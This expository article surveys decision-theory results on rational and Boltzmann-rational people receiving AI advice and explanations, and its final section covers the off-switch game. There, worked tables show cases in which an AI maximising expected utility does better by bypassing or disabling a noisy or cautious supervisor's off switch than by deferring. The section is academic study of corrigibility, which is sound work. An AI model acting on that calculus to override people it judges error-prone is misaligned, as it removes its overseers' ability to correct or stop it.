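# How assumed human rationality shapes guarantees for explanations and advice from AI

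## What does it mean to assume that a person is rational?

Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proved theorems about people who make decisions with an AI system's help. In a typical result, a person who receives the system's advice, reads an explanation of it or can overrule it ends up at least as well off as she would have been on her own. The proofs nearly always assume something about how the person forms her beliefs and how she chooses. Most often, they assume that she does both rationally, in a technical sense that comes from economics and statistics.

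A doctor sees a patient with a bad cough, and her diagnostic software recommends an antibiotic. The developer may know how often such recommendations are right, but the patient's treatment depends on what the doctor does with them. She may follow the advice, discount it because she has seen the tool fail, or misread it at the end of a long shift. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor in a similar position whose AI advisers may also favour the drugs of a company that owns or sponsors them. Knowing the software's accuracy is not enough to predict how good her final decision will be. That also takes a model of how she responds to its advice, and a guarantee about her decision is only as good as that model.

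### The decision task and the rational receiver

The models in this field start from a decision task with four parts. The first is a state y that the doctor cannot see, here whether the patient has a bacterial infection. The second is her action a, which is to treat or to wait. A utility function u(a, y) gives the value of each action in each state, and a prior P(y) gives the probability of each state before any advice arrives. If a quarter of such patients have the infection, and the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, then without advice the doctor should wait, and her expected utility is 0.75.

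The software flags 90% of patients with the infection and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. Bayesian updating combines a message m, such as a flag, with the prior. It multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of m in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

P(y | m) = P(m | y) P(y) / Σ P(m | y′) P(y′), summing over all states y′

Of all patients, a share of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 are infected and flagged, and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 are healthy and flagged, so a flag raises the probability of infection from 25% to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 75%. For an unflagged patient, the probability drops to about 3.6%. The doctor then compares actions by their expected utility under her new belief, U(a) = Σ P(y | m) u(a, y). For a flagged patient, treating has an expected utility of 0.75 and waiting has 0.25, so she treats. Across all patients, she is now right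 90% of the time.

A receiver is a person who gets an AI's message and then makes the decision. A rational receiver updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Game theorists put the same idea in terms of strategies. A strategy is a rule for what to do after every possible observation, and a best response is the strategy that does best against the other party's given strategy. The doctor's best response to this software is "treat if flagged, otherwise wait", but if the software flagged patients at random, her best response would be to ignore it.

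Once the AI also acts in the world or adapts to the person, rationality has to be described in terms of strategies. The usual framework is then the assistance game, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which both parties see only part of the world. The reward at each step is R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_A are the person's and the AI's actions, and θ stands for the person's preferences, which the AI has to infer. The person's best response to an AI strategy π_A is the strategy π_H that maximises the expected total reward E[Σ γ^t R], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In an optimal pair of strategies, each is a best response to the other, but a pair of mutual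 best responses may not be optimal, because the two parties can settle into a poor convention that neither can improve by changing strategy alone.

### The Boltzmann model and the price of noise

People do not pick the best action every time. The commonest way to allow for this is to let the receiver choose at random, with better actions more probable. A Boltzmann-rational receiver, whose behaviour economists also call quantal response, takes action a with probability

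p(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′)), summing over all actions a′

The number β is her rationality level. At β = 0 she chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows towards infinity she approaches the rational receiver. When she chooses between two actions, she takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in their expected utilities. Multiplying every utility by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the utilities.

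For the flagged patient, the gap is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In a closer case, a patient's probability of infection is 55% after the advice, so the gap is only 0.1. Treating is the better action in both cases. The table shows the chance that the doctor treats and the average utility she loses because of her noise. The last two columns show the largest loss that any gap could produce and a general upper bound on that loss.

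| β | Treats, gap 0.5 | Average loss | Treats, gap 0.1 | Average loss | Worst loss over all gaps | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 0.134 | 55% | 0.045 | 0.139 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.038 | 62% | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.003 | 73% | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 99.995% | under 0.0001 | 88% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.035 |

At β = 10, the doctor gets the clear case wrong about once in 150 patients and the close case wrong more than once in four. Each error in the close case loses less utility, but she makes so many more of them that she loses more on average in that case. In this model, most of the utility that a fairly competent person loses comes from choices between nearly equal options.

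The upper bound is log(n)/β, where n is the number of actions and log is the natural logarithm. Collina and colleagues prove it in a few lines. Write Z for the denominator of the Boltzmann formula and U* for the highest expected utility on offer. Taking logarithms of the formula gives U(a) = (log p(a) + log Z)/β. Averaging this over the receiver's own choices gives her expected utility:

Σ p(a) U(a) = (log Z − H)/β, where H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

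H is the entropy of her choices, a measure of how evenly she spreads them. Z is a sum of positive terms that includes exp(β U*), so log Z is at least β U*. Her expected utility is therefore at least U* − H/β. The entropy of a choice among n actions is at most log n, so her expected utility falls short of U* by at most log(n)/β.

With two actions, the bound is 0.69/β, which is loose. She takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + exp(β × gap)), so her expected loss is the gap times that probability. If x = β × gap, the loss is (1/β) × x/(1 + exp(x)). This loss peaks at x ≈ 1.28, where it is about 0.28/β and she errs 22% of the time. The bound is loose because entropy reaches log 2 only when the two actions are equally good, and then choosing either one loses nothing. The bound is proportionally tighter with more actions. With one best action and nine equally inferior ones, the largest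 expected loss is about 1.10/β, against a bound of 2.30/β.

The bound appeals to theorists because it extends a result about perfect choosers to imperfect ones, with a known limit on the loss. But every U in the proof is expected utility under the receiver's own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, log(n)/β limits only how far she falls short of what she thinks is best, which may be far from what is actually best.

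### Where the formula comes from

Psychologists developed the idea of random choice by studying perception. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes early experiments in which subjects judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger, and gave more erratic answers as the difference shrank. R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that people choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the total stimulus. This rule does not work for payoffs, because payoffs can be negative and because adding the same constant to all of them changes the probabilities. Replacing each payoff with its exponential fixes both problems and gives the Boltzmann formula.

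The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula, the logit model, without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists took individual choice to be intrinsically random, while McFadden treated it as deterministic. In his model, each person picks the option that is best for her, but the analyst cannot see a personal component of her utility. If those components vary independently across people and options according to a bell-like curve with a longer right tail (the Gumbel distribution), the shares of the population choosing each option follow the logit formula. In the model's most famous test, McFadden's team forecast that San Francisco's new BART railway would carry 6.3% of work trips, against an official forecast of about 15%. The true figure in 1975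 was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station.

That success is evidence about populations and lends little support to the formula as a description of one person's errors. In McFadden's interpretation, log(n)/β does not measure a loss, because every traveller got what she preferred. Similarly, a researcher who fits β to a doctor's records cannot tell from the fit alone whether the doctor's departures from the model's best action are mistakes or responses to something about the patient that the utility function omits.

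Most AI theorems interpret the formula as a description of error, an interpretation that owes much to McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. They applied the formula to game theory, let each player account for the noise in everyone else's play, and fitted the resulting model to data from laboratory games. In equilibrium, the players make noisy choices but have accurate beliefs about one another.

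A more recent derivation places the noise in what a person learns before acting. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay let a decision maker choose what to find out, and subtract an amount c from her payoff for each unit by which she reduces her uncertainty, measured as entropy. She then takes the best action given what she has learned. Her choices still look random to someone who knows the true payoffs, because learning everything was not worth the deduction. If v(a) is the true payoff of action a, she takes a with probability proportional to q(a) exp(v(a)/c), so c corresponds to 1/β. The weight q(a) is the probability that she takes that action, averaged over the situations she might face, and it depends on how good the action looked before she investigated.

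The weights cancel and leave the plain Boltzmann formula only when all the options look alike beforehand. This matters for advice because a recommendation makes the options look different. On this theory, a doctor who has just read "antibiotic" on her screen and must decide how closely to check it would lean towards the antibiotic whatever its true merit. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) rightly cites costly attention as one foundation for quantal response, but for a receiver who already has a recommendation, it supports a weighted version of the formula.

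The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that the plain formula also has a defect, which is that it treats every item on the menu as a separate option. A doctor who is indifferent between a drug and an operation chooses each half the time. If the same drug is listed under two brand names, the formula predicts that she will choose it two-thirds of the time. The decision maker in Matějka and McKay's model ignores the duplicate if she knows it is the same drug. This difference matters in practice when an AI composes the menu, because the two models can predict different effects from listing an option twice.

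### Three assumptions in one word

"Rational", as theorems about advice use the word, bundles three separate assumptions.

One assumption is that the receiver has correct beliefs about the world, which means that she starts from the right prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the doctor forgets that only a quarter of these patients have the infection and starts from even odds. The flag then raises her estimate of the probability of infection to 90% instead of 75%. If the antibiotic's side effects make it worthwhile only above 80%, she treats a patient she should not have treated.

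She also needs a correct model of the adviser, because Bayes' rule requires P(m | y), the probability that the AI sends each message in each state. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the AI's fixed strategy and the rules of the game can form calibrated beliefs, even when the AI restricts what she sees. Beliefs are calibrated if events to which she gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. If she doesn't know the exact strategy, a calibrated probability distribution over possible strategies is enough. If the AI changes between encounters, she must know its starting strategy and how it changes. Few users of commercial software know any of this.

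The remaining assumption is that a person chooses well given her beliefs, and it is the only one of the three that Boltzmann noise relaxes. In the model of Feng and colleagues, the user computes her posterior belief exactly, by Bayes' rule, and only then draws an action at random. In the quantal-response theorem of Collina and colleagues, the receiver conditions on her own observations and on the complete transcript of every conversation with every AI, however long the transcripts are.

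A variation on the doctor's case shows how much this leaves out. Suppose that a drug company sponsors the software, and that it flags half of the healthy patients instead of a tenth. A flagged patient now has a 37.5% chance of infection, so the doctor should wait whether or not the software flags a patient, for an expected utility of 0.75. A doctor who still believes the old error rate calculates a 75% chance, treats every flagged patient and gets 0.60. The Boltzmann bound puts her loss at zero, because she always chooses the option she believes is best (her β is infinite), but she actually loses 0.15. A colleague who understands the software but chooses with β = 5 gets about 0.71, so in this case a wrong belief about the AI does more harm than considerable noise in the choice.

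The Boltzmann model also leaves out systematic bias. A Boltzmann receiver with any positive β who chooses between two actions takes the one she believes is better more than half the time, and takes each equally often if she believes they are equally good. No value of β describes a doctor who prescribes whenever she is in doubt, or one who accepts whatever the screen shows. Such habits skew many decisions in the same direction, and an adviser could exploit them.

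### Why information cannot hurt a rational person who decides alone

Together, the three assumptions imply a strong result about comparing signals, and much of the later theory builds on it. A signal is any message whose probabilities depend on the state. One signal is more informative than another if someone who has the first could reproduce the second by adding noise, without knowing the true state. Suppose a faulty display replaces the software's output with a coin toss for one patient in five. Anyone with the original output and a coin could imitate the faulty display, so the original is more informative. The standard term for the degraded signal is a garbling (Tamuz, 2026, *The Value and Cost of Information*).

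The statistician David Blackwell connected this idea to the value of decisions. One signal is more informative than another exactly when every rational decision maker, whatever her utilities and prior, does at least as well with it. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that the more informative signal is at least as good for every decision, and proved the converse for tasks with two states. Other statisticians extended the converse to signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

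The direction that matters for advice is that a rational doctor can do at least as well with the better signal as with the worse one. She can garble the better signal herself and then act as she would have acted on the worse one, so her best plan must be at least as good as that. In the example, the faulty display lowers her accuracy from 90% to 82%. Further garbling can't lower it below 75%, because she can always ignore the screen and wait.

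Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. Suppose one test catches 99% of infections but flags 30% of healthy patients, while another catches 70% and flags 1%. Neither test's results can be reproduced from the other's. A doctor who fears missed infections will want the first test, and a doctor who fears needless treatment will want the second, so an AI designer cannot always pick the better signal without knowing the user's utilities.

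The proof assumes that the receiver can ignore information that does not help her. She must know how the signal relates to the state and take the best action given what she knows. A Boltzmann receiver does not reliably take the best action, and Feng and colleagues give an example in which she does worse with more information. The result also applies only to a person deciding alone. When several parties with competing interests respond to what the others know, a public announcement can leave all of them worse off, even if all are rational.

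## Why would a rational person need an explanation?

Diagnostic software often explains its recommendations. A doctor may see the recommendation "antibiotic" along with a list of the symptoms that weighed most in the prediction, a heatmap laid over an X-ray, or the records of two similar patients. Researchers have mostly judged such explanations by how faithfully they describe the AI, which doesn't show whether they help anyone make better decisions. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) proposed valuing an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specified task. They proved that most explanations bring no improvement for a rational user who has the same inputs as the AI.

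### Putting a value on an explanation

Their framework takes a decision task like the doctor's and adds the inputs x that describe the case (such as an X-ray), the AI's prediction ŷ, and the explanation z. For any set of signals V, the rational benchmark R(V) is the average utility of a rational receiver who sees those signals and knows how often each occurs with each state.

R(V) = Σ P(v) max_a Σ P(y | v) u(a, y), summing over signals v and states y

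The rational baseline R(∅) is her average utility when she knows only the prior and takes the same best action every time. In the antibiotic example, the baseline is 0.75 and the benchmark with the software's flag is 0.90, so the flag is worth 0.15.

The theoretical value of an explanation is R(X) − R(∅), the difference between using the inputs perfectly and ignoring them. The explanation itself does not appear in this formula, on the reasoning that an explanation of this kind can only help a person use the inputs, so it cannot be worth more than they are.

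Part of that ceiling may be out of reach because the person already uses some of the information. The human-complementary value, R(H, X) − R(H), accounts for this by starting from H, the judgement she makes without help. Hullman and colleagues give the example of an estate agent who prices houses. For a rational receiver who knows only the general spread of prices, perfect use of a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material cuts the average pricing error by 24.2 percentage points. If the receiver already has the estate agent's own estimate, the same three facts cut the error by only 9 points.

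The behavioural value, measured in an experiment, is the average utility that real people achieve with the explanation minus the average they achieve without it. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than the baseline.

### Two bits and a proof

Suppose a file contains two bits, each set by a fair coin toss, and the task is to say whether they differ. A person who reads only the first bit scores 50%, because the second is equally likely to match it or not. If someone attaches a truthful note, "the bits differ" or "the bits match", she scores 100%. A person who reads both bits already knows whether they differ, so she scores 100% with or without the note.

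That note just gives the answer. The example is closer to real advice if the AI makes mistakes. Suppose the AI answers "differ" unless both bits are 0. It is then right three times in four and wrong only when both bits are 1. Its explanation gives the second bit. The table shows the scores of rational readers who know the AI's rule.

| Reader | No help | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
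| Reads both bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reads only the first bit | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Reads only the second bit | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Reads neither bit | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The explanation lets the person who reads the first bit do better than either she or the AI could alone. It is useless to everyone else in the table, so its content alone does not determine its value.

The top row holds in general. Suppose the AI computes its explanation from the inputs and the prediction, and the receiver already has both. By Bayes' rule, her belief after reading it is

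P(y | x, ŷ, z) = P(z | x, ŷ, y) P(y | x, ŷ) / P(z | x, ŷ)

Given x and ŷ, only one explanation is possible, whatever the state. Both P(z | …) terms therefore equal 1 and cancel, which leaves P(y | x, ŷ), the belief she held before seeing the explanation. Her best action and expected utility don't change, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). Hullman and colleagues reach this result through Blackwell's order, by showing that each set of signals can be reproduced from the other. The result also holds if a method adds random noise to its explanations, as long as the noise is unrelated to the state, because the two terms still cancel.

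The prediction is also computed from the inputs, so the same argument gives R(X, Ŷ) = R(X), and the AI's advice is worthless too. This conclusion is odd for a doctor looking at an X-ray because the proof assumes a receiver who knows the exact probability of disease for every possible arrangement of pixels. She would diagnose at least as well as any system that works from the same image, so she would have no reason to buy one. Anyone who offers a real doctor this kind of explanation is assuming that she has some limitation the explanation can make up for. Hullman and colleagues want developers to say what that limitation is.

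### When thinking is costly

One such limit is the effort of working things out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) discusses a person who must decide whether a maze has a way through. The AI says that it does and highlights a path. An ideal reader would learn nothing from the path, because everything in it was already on the page, but an ordinary person can check a path much faster than she can find one. NP-complete problems have the same asymmetry, since finding a solution may take exponential time but checking a proposed one is quick. If the highlighted path is valid, it proves that the maze has a way through, but if it is invalid, the person still doesn't know whether another path exists.

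*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this kind of limit. In standard information theory, processing a signal can never increase what it reveals about the state, which is closely related to Hullman and colleagues' result. Xu and colleagues restrict the observer to a fixed set of prediction rules and measure how much a signal improves the best prediction those rules allow. Processing can then create usable information. An encrypted message carries as much information as its plain text, but only the plain text helps a reader who cannot break the code. Likewise, if a reader's rules can use only one bit at a time, the two-bit file gives her no usable information about the answer, while the note gives her one bit.

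*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives larger examples. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from existing axioms, and the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games, without human data.

Xu and colleagues' observer is still idealised in that, like Blackwell's receiver, she can always ignore a signal that does not help her. A person who finds a useless explanation persuasive may not be able to ignore it.

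### Which limits can an explanation repair?

Hullman and colleagues describe three receivers who fall short of the ideal. The misinformed receiver sees a blurred version of the inputs but makes the best choice she can from it. A doctor who cannot make out a faint shadow on an X-ray is misinformed, and so is the person who reads only one bit. An explanation helps a misinformed receiver if she finds it easier to interpret than the raw inputs. Hullman and colleagues argue that this is the unstated assumption behind LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how much each input contributed to a prediction.

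The misoptimising receiver is Boltzmann-rational and has correct beliefs. The proof shows that this kind of explanation leaves correct beliefs unchanged, so if β stays the same, she makes the same mistakes at the same rate as before. Boltzmann noise alone is therefore no reason to offer one.

In Hullman and colleagues' model, an explanation can help because the person uses a different decision rule. She checks whether the features it highlights match her own understanding of the task, and uses the match to estimate the probability c that the AI is right. Her decision then mixes the AI's answer, with weight c, and her own noisy choice, with weight 1 − c. Suppose these weights are the probabilities that she uses each answer, and her own choice is right with probability q. If her estimate of c is accurate, she is right with probability c² + (1 − c)q. This changes her accuracy by c(c − q), so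 she gains only when the AI is more reliable than she is. With c = 0.9 and q = 0.7, her accuracy rises from 70% to 88%, although she would get 90% by always following the AI. With c = 0.5 and the same q, it falls from 70% to 60%, even though she has judged the AI's reliability correctly.

The uninformed receiver does not know how the inputs or the predictions relate to the state, and she will not change her mind without evidence she can assess. A heatmap does not give her such evidence, but a statement that the AI is right 90% of the time could, because it refers directly to the state.

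Chen, Feng and colleagues had already proved a related result in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022). Once a person has seen the model's prediction, an explanation derived only from the model cannot improve her understanding of the right answer or of the model's errors unless she has some intuition about the task. Their example is an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. If the model highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string with sport, but cannot tell whether the association makes sense.

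Under the two theorems, the people who can benefit are those who know something about the task but cannot use all the information in front of them. What they know may also mislead them. Chen and colleagues describe an AI that highlights the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review is fake. The word is a useful sign because the fake reviews were written by online workers about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as a street or neighbourhood. A reader relying on intuition might well take the highlight for a mistake and reject good advice.

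Fok and Weld draw a stricter conclusion from the same literature, that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Hullman and colleagues reply that only the uninformed receiver needs to be able to verify it. In their view, a person who partly understands the task can benefit from an explanation that doesn't let her verify the answer, if it prompts her to use what she knows. Fok and Weld also test whether a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, while Hullman and colleagues count any improvement in the person's decisions. If a heatmap raises a doctor's accuracy from 60% to 70% and the AI alone scores 85%, the heatmap fails Fok and Weld's test but still has a positive behavioural value.

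### Explanations that carry new facts

The theorem no longer applies when the receiver could not have worked out the explanation for herself. The simplest case is an AI with inputs that she cannot see. Suppose again that the antibiotic is worthwhile only above an 80% probability of infection. A flagged patient has a 75% chance of infection, so the doctor treats nobody. But suppose half of the flags are based on a blood test she has not seen and are right 95% of the time, while the other half are based on reported symptoms and are right 55% of the time. An explanation that identifies the kind of flag helps even a perfectly rational doctor, because she can then treat the patients flagged by the blood test.

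A navigation experiment in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) fits this pattern. Participants who could see only part of a map took shorter routes when they received explanations. A computer model had ranked the explanations by how much they should help a partly informed listener, and higher-ranked explanations shortened the routes more.

Example-based explanations can also inform the receiver by showing her past cases that resemble the present one. The ideal receiver learns nothing from these cases because she already knows how inputs and states are related across the whole population. But a doctor who reasons perfectly may still learn a lot from them if she has seen few similar patients.

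Sometimes a rational person needs an explanation because they do not know how the AI itself works. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) treats an explanation as evidence for a person who maximises expected utility, such as a rejected loan applicant deciding whether to sue the lender for bias. She knows her own details and the decision but has not seen the model, so she cannot work out for herself how it weighed her application.

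Hullman and colleagues include a similar task in a 2026 revision of their paper. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and an auditor had to judge which kind of model had produced a given text. The explanations described features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can name. If those features come from inside the audited model, they can distinguish two models that write the same words, and an auditor could not infer the features from the text alone, however well it reasoned. The auditor in this demonstration was a third language model, so the results are not evidence about human auditors.

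### From the ideal reader to real ones

In another demonstration, Hullman and colleagues estimated the theoretical value for a medical decision based on chest X-rays. The state was whether a patient had cardiac dysfunction, which they inferred from blood tests, and the action was whether to perform a biopsy. The payoff was 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for a needless biopsy, and a fixed amount in between for holding off. The theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, so perfect use of the images would raise the average payoff from about 0.48 to about 0.60.

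The researchers generated explanations with LIME and SHAP, and example-based ones that showed the most similar case with the same prediction and the most similar with the opposite prediction. None of them adds anything for an ideal reader who has the image. The 0.12 is an upper limit, the same for every type, on what an explanation could help a less capable reader extract, so a developer cannot use it to choose which to build. It also doesn't measure how close doctors would come to that limit. A rule-based program made the "human" decisions in this demonstration, using findings from radiologists' reports.

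Even the upper limit is approximate. To compute it, the researchers needed the probability of disease given each image, but almost every image is unique, so an ideal reader fitted to the raw data would memorise each case and score perfectly. They therefore grouped similar images into clusters and let the ideal reader see only the cluster. A radiologist who sees the full image might notice details that the clusters lose and exceed the limit. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise experimenters to show participants the same simplified signals that the ideal reader gets.

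Hullman and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments for evidence about people. In one, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The workers were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 61.9% when they saw the label from an AI that was 87% accurate. A heatmap of influential words raised this to 72.5%. Hullman and colleagues estimated the behavioural value at about 0.10 for the heatmap, 0.08 for similar examples and 0.07 for a heatmap that highlighted words at random.

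The last figure is a reason to read the other two with caution. Random highlighting contains no information about the review, yet it produced about 70% of the real heatmap's benefit, probably because it made people accept the AI's label more often and the label was usually right. Participants with the real heatmap accepted 78.7% of the labels. Someone who accepted that share at random and reversed the rest would score 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or 71.2%. The participants scored only 1.3 points more, so how often they agreed with the AI can account for nearly all of their accuracy. With a less accurate AI, the same increase in agreement could have made their decisions worse.

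The other experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), tested this more directly because the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations gave no significant improvement over displaying the AI's confidence. Hullman and colleagues reanalysed the sentiment-classification data and estimated that the explanations' behavioural value was near zero.

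A high theoretical value is therefore only a reason to run an experiment. Hullman and colleagues also propose using the theoretical and human-complementary values to screen out explanations with little potential benefit before researchers spend money testing them. This is sensible when the person has no information beyond the inputs in the calculation. Otherwise, the screening can reject a useful explanation.

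The two-bit file shows how. Suppose the AI sees only the second bit and the person privately knows the first. The second bit alone cannot be used to predict whether the two differ, so the theoretical value is zero. If she answers "differ" every time, her answers reveal nothing about what she knows, so the human-complementary value is zero too. But an explanation that quotes the second bit would raise her score from 50% to 100%. Hullman and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that whatever a person knows will eventually show in her predictions. But a doctor who has examined the patient may have noticed something that does not affect her diagnosis until she learns what the AI found.

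## When does an assistant gain by letting a person overrule it?

So far, the doctor has made every decision herself. Suppose her software can also send a prescription straight to the pharmacy, and must choose whether to send it at once or show it to her first. Asking her is useful only if she knows something the software does not. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treated this choice as a question of safety, asking whether an AI built to maximise its user's utility has any reason to let her switch it off. They proved that it does if she is rational, and showed that the incentive can reverse if she makes mistakes.

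### The off-switch game

The AI is considering an action that is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI can act at once, which yields U, or do nothing, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it, which yields U, or stop it, which yields 0. Proposing the action represents giving advice that she can reject, and acting at once represents any way of bypassing her, such as disabling the off switch.

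Let P(allow) be the probability that she allows the action, which may depend on U. Waiting gives an expected utility of E[P(allow) × U]. Without her, the AI would take the better of acting, worth E[U], and doing nothing. Its gain from deferring to her is therefore

Δ = E[P(allow) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. For every possible U, this is at least as good as either acting or doing nothing, so it is also at least as good on average. Δ is therefore never negative, and it is positive if the AI thinks U could have either sign. Even an AI that is 99% sure of its plan should therefore ask.

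Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the gain from letting a person overrule an AI to the theorem that free information cannot hurt a rational decision maker. The person's answer is the signal, and the AI is the receiver. But an AI that waits for permission has to obey the answer, while the receiver in Blackwell's setting can ignore an unhelpful signal. This difference doesn't matter if the person's answer is always right.

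### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected utility of 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. A rational person stops the bad action and allows the good one, which gives 1.6, so Δ = +0.20. A Boltzmann-rational person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), so she sometimes stops a good action or allows a bad one. The last column of the table shows how confident the AI can be that the action is good, instead of the fixed 0.8, and still gain by deferring, given as a range.

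| β | Allows the good action | Allows the bad action | Δ at 80% confidence | Deferring pays at a confidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 100% | 0% | +0.20 | 0% to 100% |
| 2 | 98% | 12% | +0.15 | 6% to 96% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | −0.04 | 13% to 75% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% | −0.31 | 21% to 54% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −0.70 | none |

At β = 1, the person blocks 73% of bad actions, which avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.73 × 1 = 0.146. She also blocks 12% of good ones, which gives up an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.12 × 2 = 0.191. The gain given up is larger than the loss avoided, so the AI does better by acting without her. Above a β of about 1.13, it does better by letting her overrule it.

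The reversal depends on how the AI would interpret her objection. When E[U] is positive, the formula for Δ reduces to −P(stop) × E[U | stop], where E[U | stop] is the value the AI would expect from the action after learning that she had tried to stop it. At β = 1 this value is still +0.18, so the AI would go ahead, because it would think her objection was likely enough to be a mistake. At β = 2 the value is −0.77, so the AI would stop. An AI that would otherwise act therefore gains by deferring exactly when her objection would make it expect a negative value from acting.

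An AI that is certain of U gets no new information about it from a person's decision, so it gains nothing by deferring to a rational person and loses by deferring to anyone who might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the toddler is a poor judge of driving and the car can choose the right action without the child's input.

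If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the trade between its uncertainty and her errors has an exact form. For a normal variable, E[U f(U)] = μ E[f(U)] + σ² E[f′(U)]. Setting f equal to P(allow) gives

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is the rate at which P(allow) rises with U, and a correction is any case in which she overrules what the AI would have done alone. The term |μ| × P(correction) is what the AI would lose if lightning overruled it that often. The other term is the benefit of her corrections depending on U, and it carries more weight when the AI is less certain. For a Boltzmann chooser the slope is β × P(allow) × P(stop). (The original paper uses β for the reciprocal of the rationality level.)

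A designer could strengthen an AI's incentive to wait by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this can reduce the utility it produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an AI with a noisy reading of a customer's preferences and found that average utility was highest when the AI's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty reduced utility more steeply when the AI had more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain AI is also bad at deciding what to propose.

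With one AI and a Boltzmann chooser, a higher β always makes deferring more attractive, but this need not be true when two AIs respond to each other. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) computes equilibria for two AIs that can each act or ask for supervision, and that are unsure whether each one's best action depends on what the other does. Under some beliefs, an AI becomes more inclined to ask as the person becomes less rational.

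### Which mistakes matter

Boltzmann noise is only one kind of error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed for others by treating an erring person as a rational player whose utility function is random. With some probability she maximises her true utility, and otherwise she maximises its negative, so she picks the worse of the two options. The AI's decision then depends on five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average size of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that she chooses correctly in each case. Acting at once beats asking if

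P(good) × P(she stops a good action) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she stops a bad action) × average harm

This is the comparison of 0.191 with 0.146 above. The five numbers are enough only if her error rate does not depend on how much is at stake within the good actions or within the bad ones. A Boltzmann chooser violates this condition. Suppose β = 1 and good actions are worth 1 or 3 equally often. Multiplying her average error rate by the average gain gives a loss of 0.32 per good action, but the true loss is 0.21, because she makes most of her mistakes when the gain is smaller.

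The inequality also shows that an AI can have a stronger incentive to defer to a less accurate person. In the running example, a cautious supervisor who stops every bad action and 15% of good ones is right 88% of the time, but Δ is −0.04, so the AI would bypass them. A lenient supervisor who allows every good action and stops only 15% of bad ones is right 83% of the time, and the AI would defer because Δ is +0.03. Good actions are common and valuable in this example, so stopping a few of them loses more value than allowing many bad ones.

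### An AI that learns what she wants

Both models give the AI a belief about U without modelling how it forms that belief. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this step. The person first sends a message containing a set of her past choices between pairs of options. The AI fits a statistical model of her utility to those choices, then acts, does nothing or defers. Her errors come from normally distributed noise, which behaves much like the Boltzmann model. Benavoli and colleagues also object that the 2017 model treats an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. Their main result covers four cases.

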